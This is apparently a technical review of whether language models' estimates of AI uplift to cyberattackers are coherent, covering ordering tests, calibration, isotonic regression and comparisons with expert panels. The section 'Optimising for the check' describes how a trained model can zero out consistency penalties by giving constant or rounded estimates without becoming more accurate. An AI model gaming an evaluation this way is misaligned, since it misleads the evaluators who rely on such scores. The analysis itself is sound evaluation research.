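
The model predicted the first solve times of Cybench tasks from their descriptions, and its predictions reflected some of the differences in difficulty. This supports the premise that the model's difficulty judgments match the ranking, but it doesn't test whether the model uses those judgments when it estimates risk.

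Uplift increased with task difficulty for one step of an attack. The summary calls this a "positive capability-to-risk gradient", which describes an overall trend and, as with Page's test, can include falls between neighbouring levels. The prompt also included first solve times, so the model may have raised its estimates just because the times were longer. That would be a reasonable use of the prompt, but it wouldn't show that the estimates were based on what each AI could do for an attacker.

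The estimates "responded coherently" when the researchers changed the attacker's capability or the target's defences. This is evidence that the model can follow a given ordering when the change is explicit. A prompt that describes a better attacker states the change more directly than one that names a harder puzzle.

The model's estimates were close to those of one of two groups of human experts. If these were the two panels in the pilot, their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average, so no set of estimates could have been close to both. That would make matching either one a fairly easy test.

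The researchers also took AI systems with known results on both Cybench and BountyBench and compared the uplift estimated from each result. The two estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This agreement is reassuring only if the estimates vary a lot with capability, because a model that always answered close to the no-AI figure would also give similar estimates.

### Close to the experts, but sometimes out of order

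The cyber study by Murray and colleagues compared human experts with a language model on a larger problem, a ransomware attack on a small company. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each had to estimate ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability, discuss the results with the others, and then make all 50 estimates again. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five experts and answered in a single round.

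For risk factors that are probabilities, the model's estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. But for some risk factors, the model estimated a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one.

These findings are compatible. Suppose the estimates for five tasks, from easiest to hardest, were as follows:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
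|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 30% | 35% | 45% | 60% | 80% |
| Language model | 32% | 40% | 38% | 65% | 78% |

The two rows differ by 4.2 points on average and by 7 at most, and their correlation is 0.97, but the model's estimate falls from task 2 to task 3. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants at a workshop on the subject considered high correlations with human estimates promising. They are promising, but estimates that correlate highly with human ones can still be in the wrong order, especially when the expected rise from one level to the next is small.

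On factors that are quantities, such as the number of attackers, the model's estimates were up to 70% lower than the experts'. Because the differences added up, the experts' estimates implied increases in total risk that were in some cases more than ten times as large as the model's. The experts' estimates also implied that total risk rose steadily with task difficulty, while the model's produced a jagged curve.

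The experts also made mistakes. One gave an estimate one third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another, mentioned earlier, gave the same estimate at every level. Averaging over nine people can hide a mistake like the first, but it is less effective with five profiles of one model because they aren't independent experts.

A cybersecurity expert also reviewed all of the model's uplift estimates for implausible values. But a reviewer who checks estimates one at a time could find both 40% and 38% plausible, so they need to see the estimates for neighbouring capability levels side by side.

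### When AI seemed to lower the risk

Estimated total risk fell below the no-AI baseline in two of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios, partly because the model's ranges were narrower than the baseline's.

The effect of the ranges is easy to underestimate. For quantities, the study fits a curve with a lowest value a, a best guess m and a highest value b, and the average of the curve is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

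Suppose the baseline best guess is 10 attackers, with a fitted range of 5 to 40 and an average of 14.2. With AI, the best guess rises to 11, but the range narrows to 8 to 16 and the average falls to 11.3. Total risk is based on such averages, so this factor would lower it by a fifth even though the best guess went up.

Comparisons with the baseline are especially prone to this problem because the researchers built the baseline from historical data and expert review, while the language model supplied the estimates that assume AI use. Narrower ranges could reflect how the model tends to set ranges more than its assessment of attackers. The same can happen when comparing two levels of AI capability, so a tester should check the best guesses as well as the totals.

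### Estimates that rose at every level

Besides their two necessary conditions, calibration and sensitivity to evidence, Lorenz and Fritz checked whether the models agreed with human experts. They treat agreement only as supporting evidence, because experts can be wrong.

In a repeat of the pilot study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 each played five security experts, who gave estimates, read a summary of the panel's views and then revised their estimates. The average estimates of both models and both human panels rose with each harder task. They ranged from 27% to 34% for the easiest task and from 38% to 82% for the hardest.

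The estimates followed the same order in all four panels but rose by different amounts. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more pessimistic human panel by 5.0 points on average, while Claude Opus 4.1's differed by 12.8 points and were generally higher.

One task, Unbreakable, stood out because the models put the attacker's chance at 51% to 61%, while the human panels put it at 30% to 39%. Experts in the pilot had complained that this task's first solve time made it look harder than it was. Lorenz and Fritz suggest that this may explain the gap, which would mean that the human panels corrected for a fault in the ranking and the models did not.

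The models also had some help putting their estimates in the right order. Each simulated expert kept its conversation history from one task to the next, to match the experience of the human experts, so a model could look back at its 45% for the last task and easily give a harder one 50%. If the tasks came in order of difficulty, a model could have passed just by raising its estimate each time.

A revised version of the paper adds a repeat of the cyber study's ransomware scenario, with the same two models. It lists every simulated expert's first-round estimates of the average ransom under two wordings of the question, giving 20 sets of five estimates, one for each AI level. The estimates rise at all 80 steps from one AI level to the next. The median human estimate rises at three of its four steps and stays level at the other.

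The estimates were in perfect order despite the misreading described earlier, in which most of the simulated experts started from about $165,000 instead of $550,000. Their estimates at the lowest capability level were less than a third of what they should have been, but they still rose with each step up in capability.

The estimates for the number of attackers also rose, by very different amounts:

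| First-round average, from a baseline of 10 attackers | AI solves only the easiest task | AI solves all five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17 | 176 |
| Human experts | 22 | 52 |

In this case Claude Opus 4.1 estimated far more attackers than the experts did, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to give lower quantities in the original study. So language models don't all tend to be cautious about AI.

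The 80 steps probably come from prompts that asked for several estimates at once. Ten risk factors, five levels, five simulated experts and two rounds make 500 estimates per model, but the researchers used only 100 calls for each. Each reply must have contained several estimates, most likely for all five levels of one factor.

### How much the calibration results add

The two versions of Lorenz and Fritz's paper report different figures for how well the models estimated AI agents' success rates on benchmarks. The correlations with the true rates are 0.87 to 0.95 in the February 2026 version and 0.91 to 0.98 in the revision. Some of the benchmark data also changed, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on Cybench, which rose from 55% to 60%. Both versions support the same conclusion, but it helps to specify the version when quoting a correlation.

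The versions also differ on how far the Cybench correlation fell when the researchers hid the names. The February version describes it as near zero or negative, and the revised version gives the −0.22 mentioned earlier. Guessing the average of the other agents' rates gives a correlation of exactly −1, because that average falls in a straight line as the missing agent's rate rises.

Hiding the names lowered the correlation much less on BountyBench, where it stayed at about 0.82. The models could see each agent's results on two other types of task there, which gave them a pattern to work from. On Cybench, each agent had only one result, and most of the improvement came from knowing which agents the results belonged to.

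That limits what we can infer from these correlations about risk estimates. A model may have learned that one named system is stronger than another, but the AI in a risk question is hypothetical and described only by the hardest task it can solve. Predicting the results of familiar systems is a different skill from working out how an unfamiliar one could help an attacker.

### Why did some estimates fall?

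Murray and colleagues suggest three explanations for the difference between their language model and their human experts. Random variation is a fourth possibility.

The model may have judged how useful the named task was for the attack step, instead of what an AI that can solve every task up to that level could do. The study is unclear about which tasks the model saw. One passage mentions a description of the hardest task, and another implies that the model received the easier ones too. If it saw only the hardest task, it could more easily have made the mistake of considering that task alone.

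Lorenz and Fritz used a language model to classify 1,862 written rationales from the ransomware scenario. GPT-5.1 assessed the task's relevance in about 47% of its rationales, compared with about 17% for both Claude Opus 4.1 and the human experts. GPT-5.1's ransom estimates were still in perfect order, so considering relevance doesn't have to make estimates fall. The 11 types of reasoning classified in the rationales explained only 1.8% of the variation in uplift beyond what the panel and the risk factor already explained.

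Some estimates may have fallen because the ranking was wrong and the model recognized that a supposedly harder task was easier. This is plausible for BountyBench, whose ranking hardly separated the tasks that the best agent solved from those it didn't. However, a language model produced that ranking, so the estimator would have to contradict a ranking made by another model, or by itself in another conversation. The explanation is weaker for Cybench, because the solve times in the prompt reveal the official order. The models in the repeat of the pilot also seem to have relied on that order more than people did on Unbreakable. If faulty rankings are the main cause, the falls should be concentrated in the risk factors tied to BountyBench. SaferAI could check this with its existing data.

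The human experts received all the task descriptions at once, which may have led them to give steadily rising estimates. This would explain why their answers were in order, but not why the model's weren't. The experts' estimates rose more steeply on BountyBench than on Cybench, even though BountyBench's ranking is doubtful. The researchers offer other reasons for this, such as a wider range of difficulty, but the steeper rise would also be expected if the experts followed the order they were given. The 80 rising steps also fit this explanation, since those models probably saw all five levels too, but the comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different models.

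**Random variation.** In the procedure that Murray and colleagues describe, each simulated expert answers once, at a temperature that makes the answers vary. If repeated answers from one expert have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two five-expert averages has a standard deviation of 5 × √(2/5), or about 3.2 points. In the pilot and its repeat, the estimate from the panel that ended lowest rose by no more than about 11 points over four steps, an average of less than 3 points per step. If the true rise were 3 points per step, noise alone would make the estimate fall at about 17% of steps.

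Random variation and asking about each capability level separately seem enough to explain occasional small drops in the risk estimates as the assumed capability rises. Large drops would need another explanation, such as the capability having little relevance to the risk or the levels being ranked incorrectly.

Differences in interpretation could add to any of these. A risk modeller commenting on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that experts often disagree about what they are being asked, even for very narrow steps. If a model interprets the question differently from one capability level to the next, its estimates can fall without any change in its view of AI.

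### An experiment to separate the explanations

The tester can start with pairs of tasks for which the model's estimate fell and change one thing at a time.

| Change | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Ask each simulated expert 20 times instead of once | If the fall disappears, it was probably noise |
| Keep the two tasks but choose an attack step for which the harder task is more relevant | If the estimate now rises, relevance was probably the cause; if it still falls, the ranking is a better suspect |
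| Have the model rank the tasks by difficulty in separate conversations | If falls occur mainly where its ranking reverses the official one, the two disagree about difficulty |
| List every task the AI can solve, in random order, without naming a hardest one | If adding a task still lowers the estimate, neither the ranking nor a focus on the hardest task can explain the fall |
| Show all five levels in one message, in random order | If the fall disappears only here, the model needs to see the other levels to keep its estimates in order |

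Changing the attack step is the most useful of these because it separates two explanations, task difficulty and relevance to the step, that otherwise predict similar results. A harder task may be less relevant to one step and more relevant to another, but its difficulty stays the same.

The human estimates also need testing. Researchers could show new experts one task at a time, in random order, without letting them look back at their earlier answers. If these experts' estimates also fell at some levels, the smooth human results in the cyber study would be partly due to how the tasks were presented.

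Running the model would cost only about $70 for each combination of risk factor and prompt version. That covers 500 calls (five simulated experts, five levels and 20 repeats) at the 14 cents per call that Lorenz and Fritz paid.

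## What do a pass and a failure show about the reliability of the estimates?

If the true order is certain and two estimates reverse it, at least one of them is wrong by half the gap between them or more.

In the World Cup example (50% for winning, 40% for surviving the group stage), the gap g is ten points, and the algebra there showed that the two errors add up to at least g. If both errors were smaller than g/2, they would add up to less than g. So at least one error is g/2 or more, which is five points in this example.

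Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance of success on one task and a 50% chance on another that is at least as hard. At least one estimate must be off by five points or more. Without more information, no stronger bound is possible, because both true chances could be 45%, and then each estimate would be off by exactly five points. But a small reversal doesn't mean that the errors are small. If the true chances were 80% for the first task and 10% for the second, both estimates would be off by 40 points.

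If a tester knows that the true chances differ by at least m, the same algebra shows that at least one estimate is off by (g + m)/2 or more. This holds even when the estimates are tied. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rates on the shortest and longest groups of Cybench tasks differed by 85 points. If the model gave both groups the same average estimate, it would pass a test that allows ties, but at least one average would be off by 42 points or more.

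### Finding the faulty part

When the expected order isn't certain, estimates that reverse it show that at least one of these is wrong: the expected order, the difficulty measure, the way the estimates were elicited, or the model's beliefs.

Suppose a model gives a 25-minute task 55% and a two-hour task 70%. The tester can narrow down the cause in four steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Repeat both questions. If the reversal disappears, it was noise.
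2. Reword both questions, and also ask for the chance of failure. If the reversal depends on the wording, the elicitation is at fault.
3. Ask the model in a separate conversation which task is harder for it. If it names the 25-minute task, it disagrees with the difficulty measure. If it names the two-hour task, its probabilities conflict with its own judgment of difficulty.
4. Have the model attempt both tasks many times. If it solves the two-hour task more often, the ranking was wrong for this model and its estimates were in the right order.

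A logical ordering needs only the first two steps, because nobody has to check the order itself. A failure that remains after them means either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the measurement doesn't capture them faithfully. Matta and colleagues point out that either one rules out uses that need coherent probabilities. The distinction still matters for fixing the problem, since a better prompt might correct the measurement but not the beliefs.

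### What a pass leaves open

Suppose a model estimates its chances of success on three tasks as 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 when its true chances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The order is correct, but the estimates are too high by 49, 68 and 87 percentage points. Their expected Brier score is 0.67, worse than the 0.25 that the model would get by answering 0.5 every time.

The same thing can happen with any distortion that preserves order. If a model took the correct probabilities and replaced each with its square root, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 would become about 0.89, 0.71 and 0.45. No ordering test could detect the change, because a larger number always has a larger square root. But if these were the chances of success at each of three steps in an attack, the estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds would be 28% instead of 8%.

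A constant estimate never reverses a pair either, so a low violation rate means little without a count of ties.

Measuring the success rate on one task can show, through the ordering, a minimum error for the estimates on other tasks. If the tester runs the easiest of the first three tasks many times and finds a success rate of 50%, the two harder tasks can't have higher rates. The estimates of 0.98 and 0.97 are therefore at least 48 and 47 percentage points too high, even though nobody has run those tasks.

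### Calibrated estimates can be out of order

Calibration doesn't guarantee the right order. Consider four types of task, with equal numbers of each:

| Task type | True chance of success | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Half of the tasks given 0.5 succeed, because their two types have success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. Similarly, 60% of the tasks given 0.6 succeed. The estimates are therefore perfectly calibrated, yet type A gets a lower estimate than type D, which succeeds less than half as often. Of the six pairs of types, two are in the right order, two are reversed and two are tied, so Kendall's tau is zero.

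Passing both the calibration test and the ordering test is more informative than passing only one. If tasks with different true chances of success always get different estimates, in the right order, then tasks that share an estimate have the same true chance. Perfect calibration would then make every estimate exactly right. This argument fails if tasks with different true chances can get the same estimate. For example, a model that always states its average success rate is calibrated and never reverses a pair, even though its estimates can be wrong for individual tasks.

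### Enforcing the order

If the ordering is correct, a tester can use it to improve the estimates. Isotonic regression replaces them with the closest values that follow the ordering, which can't increase their total squared error against the true probabilities.

Write xᵢ for the original estimates, yᵢ for the closest ordered list and tᵢ for the true probabilities, which are also in order. Now move y a small fraction s of the way towards t:

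zᵢ = yᵢ + s(tᵢ − yᵢ)

Each zᵢ is a weighted average of yᵢ and tᵢ, so the list z is in order too. No ordered list is closer to x than y is, which means that

Σ(xᵢ − zᵢ)² ≥ Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Expanding the left side, cancelling and dividing by s gives

2 Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)(tᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ s Σ(tᵢ − yᵢ)²

This holds however small s is, so the sum on the left can't be positive. The original error is

Σ(xᵢ − tᵢ)² = Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² + Σ(yᵢ − tᵢ)² − 2 Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)(tᵢ − yᵢ)

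and since the last sum is zero or negative,

Σ(yᵢ − tᵢ)² ≤ Σ(xᵢ − tᵢ)² − Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The squared error therefore falls by at least the squared distance that the estimates moved. For the five tasks with estimates of 0.80, 0.70, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.45, that squared distance was 0.0025, so the guaranteed reduction in mean squared error is only 0.0025/5 = 0.0005. For the second model in that example, which gave the easiest task only 0.45, the mean squared error would fall by at least 0.0145. Its original estimates were therefore off by at least 12 percentage points in root mean square, whatever the true chances are.

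*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues) cites a similar guarantee for any linear constraint, such as the rule that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that either happens.

For logical orderings, the guarantee also holds for actual outcomes. Isotonic regression would change the World Cup estimates from 50% and 40% to 45% each. The total squared error then falls by 0.005 if Argentina wins the tournament or goes out in the group stage, and by 0.105 if it survives the group stage and then loses. With tasks of different difficulty, the error falls only on average over many attempts, because a model can fail the easier task and solve the harder one in a single attempt at each.

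### If the ordering is wrong

The proof holds only if the true probabilities are in the assumed order. If the model's estimates of 0.70 and 0.75 for tasks 2 and 3 are correct, isotonic regression introduces an error of 2.5 percentage points into each.

A wrong ordering doesn't always make things worse, though. Let d be how far the true chances differ in the direction that the ordering forbids. Replacing two reversed estimates with their average reduces the total squared error by

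g(g/2 − d)

which is positive as long as d is less than half of g. For tasks 2 and 3, averaging helps if the harder-ranked task is really easier by less than 2.5 points, because the model's five-point gap was then more than twice the real one.

When a difficulty ranking is only roughly right, correcting the average estimates of large groups of tasks is safer than correcting the estimates for individual tasks, because the evidence that success falls with solve time is much stronger for large groups. The tester can then shift every estimate in a group by the same amount, which preserves any correct differences between the model's estimates within that group.

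### Are consistent models more accurate?

A pass could still be useful evidence if models that give consistent estimates also tend to give accurate ones. Paleka and colleagues tested this on questions with known outcomes. They correlated how badly each forecaster violated ten consistency checks with its Brier score. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

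The table gives the correlations for the guaranteed-profit score. The third column shows whether a forecaster who always answers 50% would pass each check, which follows from the check's definition.

| Check | What must hold | Does always answering 50% pass? | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
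| Both events | "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Either event | "A or B" lies within the limits set by A and B | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Negation | A and "not A" add up to 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same estimate | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Both and either | "A and B" plus "A or B" equals A plus B | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | A equals its average after learning whether B is true | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
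| Exclusive parts | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | The same for three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten combined | | No | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Results on the consequence check, the only check that tests just an ordering, correlate modestly with accuracy. They were no better a guide to forecasting skill than results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The forecasters' MMLU error rates correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on questions from the forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions.

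On the forecasting sites, the three checks that a constant estimate fails had an average correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.41 for the other seven. On the news questions, the averages were 0.70 and 0.03. This makes sense, because a forecaster needs estimates of roughly the right size to pass those three checks.

But these correlations are quite uncertain. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, which left at most 14, and several of those differed only in whether the model reasoned step by step. Even if all 14 were independent, a correlation of 0.51 would have a 95% interval from about zero to 0.8. The models also date from 2024, and Paleka and colleagues caution that the trend may not hold for later ones. They acknowledge that part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, in which case making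 a model more consistent wouldn't necessarily improve its forecasts.

### What happens when consistency is enforced

Their attempt to make GPT-4o-mini more consistent, described earlier, tests this directly. The system adjusted the estimates for related questions so that they agreed, then kept only the estimate for the original question. The table also gives the Brier scores on the news questions after four rounds.

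| Related questions used | Consequence failures | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.185 |
| Paraphrases | 2% | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 6% | 0.173 |
| Negations | 3% | 0.201 |
| Negations and paraphrases | 0% | 0.202 |

The only version that never failed the ordering check was also the least accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that enforcing consistency did not reliably improve accuracy.

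This is compatible with the projection proof, which covers the total error over a set of estimates, not the error of each one. Suppose a model correctly gives an event 30% but gives its negation only 40%, when the true chance is 70%. The closest consistent pair is 45% and 55%. The total squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.045, but the estimate for the original event is now 15 points too high. A forecaster that keeps only that estimate becomes less accurate. The system based its adjustments on a trader's profit instead of squared distance, but the same problem arises. If GPT-4o-mini handles negated questions badly, using them to correct its forecasts would often make those forecasts worse.

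The gain from paraphrases doesn't prove that consistency helps either. The system averages the two wordings' estimates on a logarithmic scale, and averaging noisy estimates usually improves accuracy anyway.

### Evidence from human judges

The link between coherence and accuracy is better established in people. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a questionnaire on the rules of probability, including monotonicity, the rule behind ordering constraints. In three forecasting tournaments, people with higher questionnaire scores were more accurate, and these scores predicted accuracy better than any other personal characteristic the study measured. In an earlier study of 243 users of a forecasting site, Ho and Budescu (2020) found a correlation of −0.41 between questionnaire scores and Brier scores, which are lower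 for more accurate forecasts. Because a correlation of that size explains about 17% of the variation in accuracy, many people who know the rules still forecast badly.

*How generalizable is good judgment?* examined the link from the other direction by testing superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. They equalled or outperformed other forecasters and undergraduates on tests that included coherence.

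Some early studies found no consistent link. Collins and colleagues think these were too small to detect one. The studies also scored coherence in a way that let opposite errors cancel out, which would hide a real link.

A reanalysis of data from two earlier projects tested whether a group's average answer becomes more accurate when people with more coherent estimates get more weight. In the first project, 58 students judged the probability of related statements on 60 topics, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Weighting by coherence cut the average error by up to 21.4%. In the second, 2,858 people calculated probabilities from statistics they were given, and the error fell by up to 38.0%. Both figures are the best results from many combinations of weighting method and group size.

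Coherence seems to have helped for different reasons in the two projects. In the second, the correct answers followed from the rules of probability, so the task itself was to follow those rules. In the first, people who knew that Armstrong came first would give coherent answers without thinking about probability at all, so coherence was a sign of knowledge. It was a better sign when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire, because people could make their answers to consecutive statements fit together without knowing the facts.

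If the same holds for language models, correctly ordered estimates are better evidence of accuracy when they come from separate conversations than when they come from a single message, where the model can sort the tasks.

In the first project, coherence on one topic also did little to predict accuracy on other topics, so a model that orders software tasks correctly may still be unreliable about cyberattacks. In the second project, four people answered 50% to every question. Their answers were coherent but uninformative, and were wrong by about 25 points on average, yet the weighting counted them more heavily because they were coherent.

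Even for human forecasters, coherence is mainly useful when there is no track record. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) lists coherence among several predictors of a forecaster's accuracy, but notes that past accuracy is consistently a better predictor than any of them.

### Optimising for the check

A developer who trains a model to avoid violations, or picks the prompt that produces the fewest, may get a better score without better estimates. Suppose the training penalty is the size of each reversal. The model can reduce the penalty to zero by learning which tasks are harder or by giving every task the same estimate. The second solution is easier to learn if the model has trouble judging difficulty. Rounding estimates to the nearest 25% also removes violations, and a developer comparing prompts could choose one that leads to rounding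 without noticing that the rounding improved the score.

Paleka and colleagues warn that training on consistency could have this effect. In their experiment, enforcing consistency between questions and their negations reduced violations of that rule but made the forecaster less consistent overall, with the average guaranteed profit across all ten checks rising from 0.030 to 0.046. They suggest training on a random selection of checks, or having a second model look for checks that the first is likely to fail. Both would make shortcuts harder to find, but a model could still learn to give estimates that are consistent and wrong.

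It is better to train on known outcomes and use the ordering test only for evaluation, because a score such as the Brier score penalizes a constant estimate whenever the true chances differ. If developers train on an ordering, they should evaluate the model on different tasks and with a different kind of constraint, and report ties and discrimination along with violations.

### Tests that supply what ordering cannot

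Checks that involve addition can close some of the gaps without outcomes, because they can detect distortions that preserve order. Suppose two exclusive events have chances of 0.2 and 0.3, so the chance that either happens is 0.5. The model that replaces every probability with its square root would give the two events about 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to about 1, but it would give only 0.71 to the chance of either. A model that distorts every correct probability in the same way, and still gives certain events 100%, can pass every check of this kind only if the distortion is zero. But a model with coherent, mistaken beliefs would also pass.

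Other gaps require outcomes:

| What an ordering test leaves open | Further test | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the estimates are too high or too low | Calibration | Outcomes on similar tasks |
| Whether the estimates distinguish successes from failures | AUROC, with a count of ties | Outcomes on similar tasks |
| Whether the estimates fall by the right amount as tasks get harder | Hard-easy coefficient | Success rates at several levels of difficulty |
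| Whether one forecaster is more accurate than another | Brier score | Outcomes on the same questions for both |

Scoring estimates against outcomes can also compare forecasters who all pass an ordering test. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds convert the Brier score to a scale on which always answering 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. On a benchmark of real forecasting questions, superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best language models scored 67.9%.

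Combining different kinds of question can make calibration look better than it is. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) notes that the usual ways of splitting a Brier score into calibration and discrimination generally assume repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. If types A and B in the earlier table were data conversion and riddles, checking them separately would show 40-point errors that cancel out when the two are combined.

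For risk estimates, the closest outcomes available for comparison come from related tasks, such as the agents' success rates that Lorenz and Fritz had models predict. Across three sets of security tasks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for guessing the mean of the other results. But the ranges that the simulated experts considered plausible contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set. A risk model that treated those ranges as near-certain limits would understate the uncertainty.

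On one of the three sets, the largest error came when the missing agent was better than every agent the model had seen, so the model had to extrapolate. Many risk questions also require extrapolation, because they concern AI systems more capable than any whose effects on attacks people have observed. Calibration on existing agents is therefore the weakest evidence for the risk estimates that matter most. An ordering test still applies to those estimates, but it can only check that the estimate for the more capable system isn't lower.
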